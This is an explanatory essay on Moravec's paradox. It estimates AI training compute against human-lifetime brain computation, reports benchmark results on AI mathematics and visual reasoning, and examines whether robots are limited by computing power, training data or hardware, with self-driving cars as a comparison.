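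The training was new in its size. AlexNet needs about 1.4 × 10⁹ operations to classify a picture, and learning from a picture takes about three times as many. The Toronto group went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times:

1.2 × 10⁶ pictures × 90 × 4.3 × 10⁹ operations ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

They did this on two graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each. The table shows how long the same work would have taken on the computers Moravec described, counting one instruction as one FLOP.

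| Computer | Operations per second | Classifying one picture | Training AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI computer, 1960 to 1990 | 10⁶ | 23 minutes | 15,000 years |
| AI researcher's computer, 1998 | 5 × 10⁸ | 3 seconds | 29 years |
| Home computer, 2008 | 10¹⁰ | 0.14 seconds | 18 months |
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | About 10¹² in practice | 0.001 seconds | 5 to 6 days |

Moravec's 10,000 MIPS was a reasonable estimate of what it takes to run a program like AlexNet. The comparison isn't exact, because AlexNet only names the main object in a picture and doesn't locate it in three dimensions. A home computer of 2008 could have used it to classify seven pictures per second. But training the network on that computer would have taken 18 months, and researchers have to train many versions to find one that works, so hardly anyone would have tried.

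The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, enough to train AlexNet in about two days at full speed. That complicates the table's apparent evidence that hardware held AI back. Moravec would say that nobody was going to use such a machine for an uncertain experiment in vision, and he was probably right. But anyone who had tried would also have lacked the labelled pictures to train on. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet in 2009, using photographs from the internet and paying thousands of people online to label them.

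Even 1.2 million labelled pictures were barely enough to train AlexNet. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, and it memorised its examples instead of learning what they had in common until its designers took two precautions. They trained it on many shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, and they randomly switched off half the neurons in two of the layers at each step, a new method called dropout. They also used a simpler rule for how strongly each neuron responds, which let a smaller test network learn six times faster. AlexNet therefore depended on cheap chips, a huge labelled collection and some recent inventions as well as the ideas from the 1980s.

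These causes were connected, since the data depended partly on hardware. Cheap computers and digital cameras had filled the internet with photographs.

### Training runs larger than a lifetime

Since AlexNet, companies have increased training compute by a factor of about two billion. OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to train in 2018, and its GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ in 2026, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an earlier model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

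If a human lifetime takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-6 Astra's training equalled 100 to 10,000 lifetimes. Some leading models used much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and "in many cases they used considerably less". Training with 10²⁶ FLOP would still equal at least ten lifetimes. A commenter noted that Anthropic's claim covers most of the models it released in 2026, so its largest ones may have used more.

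The computing power to match a human brain's computation over a single lifetime is no longer scarce. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times in a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each run would exceed the top of the lifetime range.

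Such systems do not match people at everything, as they would if a lifetime's computation were all that a machine needed. They are far better at some tasks and worse at others. Erdil noted in 2024 that many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about them fairly accurately. A person reading four words per second would need about three and a half hours to read the same text. Erdil attributes the machines' weakness on other tasks to the brain's better methods.

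### How much better methods contributed

Faster and larger computers explain only part of AI's progress, because the computation needed to reach a fixed standard has also fallen. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 researchers could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, whereas Cotra had assumed it would halve every two to three years.

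Combining the eight-month figure with the growth of training compute gives a rough idea of where recent progress came from. Better methods are worth 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 doublings a year. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months, which adds 12 ÷ 5.2 = 2.3. But the computation that a dollar buys doubles only every 1.7 years, or 0.6 times a year. The total is then

0.6 (cheaper chips) + 1.7 (more money and longer runs) + 1.5 (better methods) = 3.8 doublings a year.

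Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Moravec based his forecasts on the price of computation, but falling prices account for only about a sixth of that growth. He did not expect anyone to spend millions on AI, but companies spent billions once the early results looked promising.

This sum treats methods and computing power as separate, but some methods may help only on big machines, as Mark Xu suggested. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that saves about 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025. Earlier work had credited better methods with a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, but using small experiments and published results,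 they could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation.

Some of the progress credited to methods therefore seems to have depended on hardware too, and no calculation like the one above can separate their contributions exactly. The prices users pay reflect both kinds of progress. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

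### Mathematics without a body

In 1998 Moravec offered a theorem as evidence that AI was finally starting to benefit from faster machines. Two years earlier, a program called EQP had proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer:

5 × 10⁷ instructions per second × 3 × 10⁶ seconds = 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions.

A machine that matched his estimate for the brain could do that in a second and a half. If speed had been the main obstacle in mathematics, faster computers should have solved many other famous problems. They solved few for almost thirty years, because EQP could only search for proofs in a narrow formal setting, and most of mathematics has far too many possible steps to search that way.

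Language models changed this in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls the disproof the first historically significant proof from an AI model. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), describes 372 results that OpenAI released at once in October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is impractical to improve even slightly on the standard approximation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

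The Riemann hypothesis, which describes how closely the prime numbers follow a simple statistical pattern, had been open since 1859. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of it. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

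Three days later, models from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This means that the permanent, which has a formula very similar to one that computers evaluate easily, can't be calculated with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. A quantity with a short definition can therefore take an enormous amount of computation, however cleverly those operations are arranged.

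They did all this without bodies, which is further evidence against Brooks's view that sensing and moving have to come first. The order in which AI gained these abilities fits Moravec's landscape of human abilities, which ranks theorem proving as relatively easy for computers.

The results are weaker evidence for his explanation. Models that prove theorems use far more computation than EQP did, but they also learned from much of what people have written about mathematics and use methods that nobody had in 1996. One of OpenAI's October results shows how to multiply two n × n grids of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, where the best previous method took about n^2.37. For n = 10,000, that would cut the number of steps to about a third. Such formulas ignore constant factors, so the method may not be faster on any real chip, but it illustrates how the computation a task requires can fall while the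 hardware stays the same.

### Easy questions about pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite end of the range, with questions that people find easy but that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be one that seemed absurd for a leading model to fail. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

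For each question, Kelly and colleagues wrote variants that changed details such as names or layout but required the same skill. Four people then tried the original with only pen and paper, and unless at least three got it right, the researchers dropped the question and all its variants. After further checks they had 136 families of four questions, 544 in all, covering 20 basic skills. More than half of the questions include a picture.

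They put each question to 18 models six times. The five best answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. A stricter score gives the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this score. If errors had struck at random, a model with 97 percent accuracy would have managed only

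0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61, or 61 percent.

The errors were therefore concentrated in certain questions, and different companies' models often failed the same one.

Nobody asked people to answer 16 times, so the 86 percent doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people. On the original questions, people were right 90.8 percent of the time on a single try, below the best models' scores. People made mistakes most often on logic and procedures. For example, three out of four missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

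By contrast, about 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, according to an AI judge, and a second judge gave nearly the same share. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were involved in 16 percent of the cases where a model failed a question. Clutter still causes mistakes on machines vastly faster than the 10,000 MIPS at which Moravec expected programs to cope with it, though those programs had much narrower tasks.

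Kelly and colleagues also varied how much text a model could write to itself before answering, which changes the compute needed to run it. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the stricter score.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Mathematics and procedures | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 tokens | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| High | 6,616 tokens | 97.5% | 69.9% |

With over 200 times as much reasoning, the model became nearly perfect at mathematics and procedures but barely improved at vision. Newer models have improved much more on the same vision questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4 percent. Some change in how the companies built or trained these models evidently helped more than extra reasoning did.

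People and models also found different skills difficult. Across 19 skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This comparison is close to the graph that Narayanan said nobody had drawn for Moravec's paradox. But the questions were chosen to be easy for people and to make models fail, which is the fault he warned about. A broad sample of tasks might give a weaker correlation. *Humanity's First Exam* is therefore better evidence that models have particular visual weaknesses than that those weaknesses are typical. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses in models.

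### One bottleneck or three inputs

Erdil describes a view common at Epoch AI as an alternative to Moravec's. In that view, an AI system's performance depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so a system that is better overall must be better in at least one of them. Moravec's view is that computing power sets the pace and the other two follow.

For vision before 1990, Moravec was right that weak computers were enough to explain the failure. Training a network to AlexNet's accuracy on a 1-MIPS computer would have taken more than 300 years, even with the methods of 2019, which needed 44 times less computation than the original. To overcome this limit, McCarthy's two Newtons and three Einsteins would have had to find much better methods than actual researchers found in three decades. By the same calculation, a supercomputer could have trained AlexNet in days from about 1998, but the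 pictures needed to train it did not exist, which weakens Moravec's case for those later years.

The comparison with a human lifetime is not conclusive, because it depends on how much computation the brain performs. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra's training used only about a thousandth of that. A defender of Moravec could then attribute every remaining weakness to inadequate hardware.

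A shortage of computing power explains the uneven results less well. The model that misreads a bunch of keys runs on the same chips as the one that solves the logic puzzles, and usually it is the same model. However much computation the brain really uses, the same training gave that model very different levels of skill at the two tasks. The experiment with longer reasoning also suggests that computing power was not the limit, but writing more text may not help a model see details that it missed when it first processed the picture. Vision might still benefit from more computation at that stage or during training.

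A cleaner test would train several models on the same pictures by the same method, each with more computation than the last. If the visual errors kept shrinking towards zero, computing power would be a sufficient explanation. If they levelled off until someone added different pictures or changed the method, an explanation that combined computing power, training pictures and method would be better. New releases can't settle this, because companies usually change all three at once.

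Moravec's view seems to work best in areas like games and mathematics, where more computing power also produces more data. AlphaGo Zero generated its own training examples by playing against itself, and a computer can check every proof a model attempts. Recognising photographs, by contrast, required thousands of people to label what was in them first.

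## What limits robots: computing power, data or bodies

When a robot fails at a task that people find easy, its computer may be too slow, its program may have been trained on too few examples, or its hands and sensors may not be good enough. If computing power is the limit, the robot should do better with a faster computer, or in a simulator that pauses while the computer works. If data is the limit, the same robot should do better after training on more examples. If the body is the limit, a person operating the robot by remote control should fail too.

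### A robot's computer against Moravec's estimate

Robot makers can now buy a computer that performs more operations per second than Moravec thought a brain does. NVIDIA's January 2026 specification for Jetson Thor, a palm-sized robot computer, lists a peak of 2,070 trillion operations per second (about 2 × 10¹⁵), which is about 20 times Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴.

The peak applies only to 4-bit numbers, which can take just 16 values, and only if the chip can skip half of them because they are zeros. With 32-bit numbers, the computer's 2,560 cores can do roughly

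2,560 cores × 2 operations × 1.57 × 10⁹ ticks per second ≈ 8 × 10¹² operations per second,

which is about a quarter of Moravec's estimate after Grace's conversion to FLOP/s. Even so, 8 × 10¹² is more than the 5 million MIPS that Moravec assigned to a monkey, and robots still handle objects much less well than monkeys do.

Memory is a tighter limit. Jetson Thor holds 128 gigabytes, about 800 times less than Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ bytes, and can read 273 gigabytes per second. If a program has to read all its stored numbers before each movement and the robot makes ten movements per second, the program can be at most 27 gigabytes. The largest language models don't fit, so a robot has to use a smaller network or send its camera pictures to a data centre and wait for an answer.

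If Moravec was right about the brain's computing power, slow processors can no longer explain why robots are clumsy. In 2008 he said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some skills once they had this much computing power. But he also expected researchers to need some time with the new machines, so a few years of clumsiness doesn't refute him. His estimate may also be too low. The top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is about 50 times Jetson Thor's peak.

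### How robots learn from demonstrations

*Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that until about 2021, language and vision networks mostly helped robots recognise objects and interpret commands, while engineers wrote the program that moved the arm. In a vision-language-action model, one network takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the movement.

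Developers usually start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the internet. People then steer a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records camera images and the position of every joint. For each moment of the recording, developers train the network to predict the operator's next movement from the images and the task instruction, until its movements resemble the operator's.

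OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, represents a movement of one arm with seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It rounds each number to one of 256 values and predicts them the way a language model predicts words. A movement therefore takes 7 × log₂(256) = 56 bits to write down, though most of those bits are predictable from the previous movement. Newer models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into a short stretch of smooth motion.

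When a robot learns by copying an operator, one small error can lead to another. If the gripper drifts a centimetre from where the operator held it, the next camera image differs slightly from any in the recordings, so the next movement is likely to be worse. More varied demonstrations help because they include more of these situations and show how to recover from them.

### The 100,000-year gap

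The roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks robots have far too few recordings to learn from. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings.

The text alone accounts for most of his figure. Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (2025). Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, allows 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words per minute for a fast reader. Then

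15.6 × 10¹² tokens ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 words per minute ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ minutes, or about 76,000 years without sleep.

Counting tokens instead of time gives a similar ratio. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) puts the largest open collection of robot data at about 1/200,000 of the text that language models use.

Goldberg concludes that robot data would take 100,000 years to catch up at the current rate of collection. He doesn't expect that rate to last, and he accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. A 100,000-fold gap is 16.6 doublings, so the gap would close in about 17 years if the largest dataset doubled every year.

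People who are more optimistic than Goldberg, such as the author of *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, propose to speed up collection with simulation and larger fleets of robots. Others want to use videos of people. Goldberg has an objection to the cheaper methods:

- Simulation works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but handling an object depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.
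- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but a flat picture doesn't reveal exactly how the fingers moved in three dimensions.

Robots have learned at least one difficult manual skill in simulation. In 2019 an OpenAI robot hand solved a Rubik's cube after practising only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. OpenAI varied the simulated friction, weights and sizes so widely that the real cube was one more variation. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in only a fifth of its attempts. A standard puzzle-solving program chose which face to turn, so the 13,000 years of practice went into turning the faces without dropping the cube.

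Developers are also using more recordings of people. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that some recent models were trained on 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, and that one from NVIDIA was also trained on 20,000 hours of first-person video. *UniWAM* (2026) describes a model trained on about 5,000 hours of robot recordings and 5,000 hours of recordings of human hands.

The largest increase has come from the company Generalist. Its workers wear pincers that record their movements and what they see as they do manual jobs. It had collected more than half a million hours of these recordings by spring 2026, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The table compares its datasets with Goldberg's 100,000 years, which is about 880 million hours.

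| Model | Hours of data | Equivalent, day and night | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Physical Intelligence, 2024) | 10,000 | 1.1 years | 88,000-fold |
| GEN-0 (Generalist, November 2025) | 270,000 | 31 years | 3,200-fold |
| GEN-1 (Generalist, April 2026) | 500,000 | 57 years | 1,800-fold |

The gap shrank 50-fold in about a year and a half. Much of that came from replacing robots with cheap pincers, a change that can't be repeated, but more spending could close the rest. At $20 an hour, 880 million hours of work would cost about $18 billion.

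Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a scaling law for robots, in which errors in predicting the next movement fall steadily as data grows, and says that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Five months later, The Robot Report wrote that GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time on tasks where earlier models managed 64 percent, worked about three times as fast, and needed only an hour of robot data for each task. A robot with a 64 percent success rate would complete ten repetitions in a row about once in 90 tries, while one with a 99 percent rate would do so about nine times in ten. Generalist chose these tasks, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some jobs need better than 99 percent.

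Generalist's results are good evidence that more practice helps. They don't show that robots need 100,000 years of it, because Goldberg's figure is the amount that language models happen to use. By LeCun's count, GEN-1's data covers as many hours as about 30 four-year-olds have been awake in total. If hours were all that mattered, GEN-1 would handle objects better than any four-year-old. Children must therefore learn more from each hour, perhaps because evolution prepared their brains for it or because they can feel what they touch.

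### Language models at the controls

In September 2026 researchers began to test whether a model could control a robot with almost no robot data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, connected GPT-6 Astra to RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. At each turn the model received pictures from three cameras and the position of each gripper, and it output the next gripper positions. Ordinary geometry software then calculated how to move the joints to reach them. The researchers did not train the model further.

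GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 completed only 0.9 percent with the same controls. The best of 40 robot policies completed 19.3 percent, but the policies did not get the written task descriptions that the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra.

The average combines very different results on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 percent of tasks that involved completing an equation with blocks, which no policy solved. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, while the best policy did so 59 percent of the time. It built a tower in 2 percent of attempts, compared with 79 percent for the best policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

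*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robotics company Galbot, also tested GPT-6 Astra together with a trained policy, π0.5. π0.5 proposed each stretch of movement, and GPT-6 Astra accepted or replaced it. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used another simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum, to compare GPT-6 Astra with three other general models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The table combines results from the three studies.

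| Simulated test | General model alone | Trained robot policy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, all 42 tasks (success) | 22% | 19% | not tested |
| RoboDojo, precision tasks (success) | 4% | 17% | not tested |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks chosen by Galbot (success) | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| RoboLab, mostly simple pick-and-place (success) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Ten tasks with many-fingered hands (progress out of 100) | 17 | 44 | 62 |
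| RoboColiseum, general manipulation (score out of 100) | 39 to 47 | 63 to 66 | not tested |

The general models are best at working out what to do. On RoboColiseum, they scored 86 to 99 out of 100 for following instructions, but all four scored zero at stacking bowls because they kept failing to grip the rim. Trained policies do better when success depends on contact or careful finger movements. In Galbot's ten RoboDojo tasks, π0.5 supplied 86 percent of the steps and GPT-6 Astra 14 percent, yet the combination succeeded three times as often as π0.5 alone.

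This is some evidence against the view that robots mainly need enormous amounts of robot data. The jump from 0.9 to 22.5 percent between two OpenAI models came from OpenAI's general improvements to the model, and nobody outside the company can say how much of it was due to computation, data or method. The jump resembles the sudden progress in computer vision that Narayanan warned might happen again in robotics. The weak results on precision tasks still fit Goldberg's view, because text and pictures contain little information about how hard to squeeze an object.

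The studies have conflicting results on whether demonstrations help. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra one successful example before each attempt, and its success rate fell from 22.9 to 17.9 percent. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboICL*, had more success by selecting moments from throughout the demonstration and showing the pictures before and after each movement. They recorded the model's own attempts in the same format so that it could compare them with the demonstration. Its average progress over 30 RoboDojo tasks was 51 out of 100, compared with 34 for the best policy. It averaged 78 at putting a coin into a narrow slot, a task on which no earlier method had scored above 19.

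Liu and colleagues also tried three tasks on a real robot arm: putting a peg in a hole, folding a towel and building a small bridge. The average progress score rose from 14 out of 100 without a demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. Even with three, the arm got the peg into the hole in only two of five attempts, and its folding score fell from 100 to 40 when the researchers used a larger towel. Still, a few minutes of demonstration helped a lot, so a model that already knows a lot may need far less robot data than Goldberg's comparison suggests.

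### Fifty-five minutes of thinking for a minute of movement

All these simulators stop the clock while the model works. Galbot's 30-second walking test took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each:

250 calls × 40 seconds = 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

A real robot would have fallen over during the first call. Slowness wasn't the only problem, because the simulated robot also failed to reach its goal in all five attempts.

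In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra first studied the training demonstrations and wrote itself notes and short programs. Each attempt could then run for up to ten times the usual number of steps, which gave the model more chances to correct itself. Success on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9 percent, with the largest gains on precision tasks. So in many of the attempts that failed under the usual limit, the model had run out of steps before it could fix its mistakes.

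That supports the computing-power explanation, although in a form that Moravec's estimate leaves out. The usual RoboDojo limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but GPT-6 Astra took an average of 55 minutes to compute each attempt. The same model would have to run 40 to 400 times faster to keep up with a real robot. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as it has recently, this would take about 9 to 15 years. Better methods could shorten that time, but cheaper chips might not, because adding chips doesn't always speed up a single answer.

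The same researchers built a simulated flat in which time keeps passing while a model decides what to do. GPT-6 Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but by the time it did so, 90 seconds had passed and the egg was charred. In another attempt, it left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table.

In tests on eight real robots, without demonstrations, the model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts and folded cloth with one of the arms in 2 of 4. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own tests on real robots after the model repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged the equipment. Extra attempts therefore carry a much greater risk of lasting damage outside a simulator.

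### Hands, cameras and touch

Robot training data gives some evidence about whether bodies are what limits robots. Most of the data comes from people who successfully steered robots through tasks, so the arms and grippers must be good enough for those tasks. This evidence slightly overstates what the robot's body can do, because the operator usually stands nearby and can see things that the robot's cameras can't.

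The difference can decide whether an attempt succeeds. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a one-armed robot tried to put a flower in a vase, but its wrist camera couldn't see the vase's mouth, and the robot dropped the flower on the table. On a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the vase, then inserted the flower.

Knowing how to use a hand can matter more than the hand itself. The model failed all three attempts to grasp a toy with a many-fingered hand on a real robot. After people wrote short scripts for closing the fingers, it succeeded three times out of three. The hardware also had limits. The model received no signal of how much load its commands put on the fingers. They stalled during repeated grasps, and the attempt had to stop when the hand reached 62 °C. Both of another robot's attempts to collect flowers ended because its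 torso overheated.

Huang and colleagues removed information from their simulated robot piece by piece. With all of it, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten tasks. Without depth measurements it completed eight, and without a description of the gripper's shape it completed seven and took twice as long. They ran each task only once, so a difference of one task means little. On a real robot, the model repeatedly failed to fold a towel using ordinary cameras but succeeded once it also had depth measurements.

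Experiments suggest that adding touch helps robots. In 2017 Roberto Calandra and colleagues recorded more than 9,000 grasps with a gripper whose fingertips photograph the dent an object makes in soft gel. A network that used these pictures together with an ordinary camera predicted more accurately whether a grasp would hold than one that used the camera alone. But touch is not always necessary. OpenAI's hand turned the Rubik's cube without using touch sensors, and Physical Intelligence's robot did most of Holson's household tasks by sight. Brooks may therefore be right that touch matters for human dexterity but overstate how many useful jobs require it.

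Skilled touch involves a lot of information. In *High-resolution tactile observation makes hidden racket-control mechanisms learnable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave badminton players a glove with 864 sensors that recorded the pressure on the hand 100 times per second. With only half the sensors, they could identify just 57 percent of the boundaries between parts of the hand that worked together. Recording only 30 times per second lost more than a third of the timing patterns between those parts.

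They also used measurements from the glove to teach 12 learners how to change their grip. After ten minutes of practice, these learners' ratings from experts rose by 0.72 levels on a four-level scale, compared with 0.05 for 12 others who were told only what level they had reached. The measurements contained useful information that the learners could not feel clearly enough to work out for themselves.

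Speed also matters. In a model that Tian and colleagues fitted to their recordings, the experts' hands responded to touch after about 38 milliseconds. A 40-second call to GPT-6 Astra takes about a thousand times as long. Even with perfect touch sensors, a model this slow would need a separate, fast program to adjust the grip. Most general-purpose robot datasets contain no touch data, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, so the lack of good touch sensors is also partly a data problem.

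### Driving

Driving is a useful comparison because the body was never the main obstacle. A car already has an engine, and a program can control it with little more than a steering angle and a speed. If a driver chose among 32 combinations of the two, twice per second, the information rate would be

log₂(32) × 2 = 10 bits per second,

about the rate that Zheng and Meister give for human behaviour. A forecaster who judged difficulty by that rate would have expected driving to be among the easiest physical jobs to automate.

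Early progress seemed to confirm this. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for 98 percent of a journey across the United States, while people worked the pedals. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

The difficult part of driving is mostly in rare events, and an average rate hardly registers them. Suppose a driver has to make an emergency stop once in every 100 hours. At two decisions per second, that is one decision in 720,000. The stop carries log₂(720,000), or about 19.5 bits, when it happens, but its contribution to the average is only

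19.5 bits ÷ 720,000 ≈ 0.00003 bits per decision.

A program that never made the stop would have almost the same information rate as a good driver, until it hit somebody.

Rare events also make it slow to prove that a car is safe. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

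ln(20) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile) ≈ 275 million miles.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared after fewer miles. Waymo's researchers compared its first 56.7 million miles without a driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By then machines could drive more safely than people, at least on the roads Waymo had chosen. By the spring of 2025 the company was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

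Goldberg attributes this success to a combination of methods. Waymo's engineers wrote separate modules that they could test one at a time, and used learning where it worked better. Once the cars were good enough to carry passengers, every trip supplied more data. When a car encounters something unfamiliar, a person can still guide it remotely. Goldberg recommends the same approach for other robots, and his company, Ambi Robotics, follows it. Its package-sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, which The Robot Report published in September 2025, he said he didn't expect humanoid robots to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years.

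Waymo's cars still make mistakes in decisions that would seem trivial if measured in bits. In late 2025 the company recalled its software because cars in Austin had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Whether to stop is a yes/no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, but the car has to recognise the bus, its flashing lights and the rule that applies to them to answer correctly.
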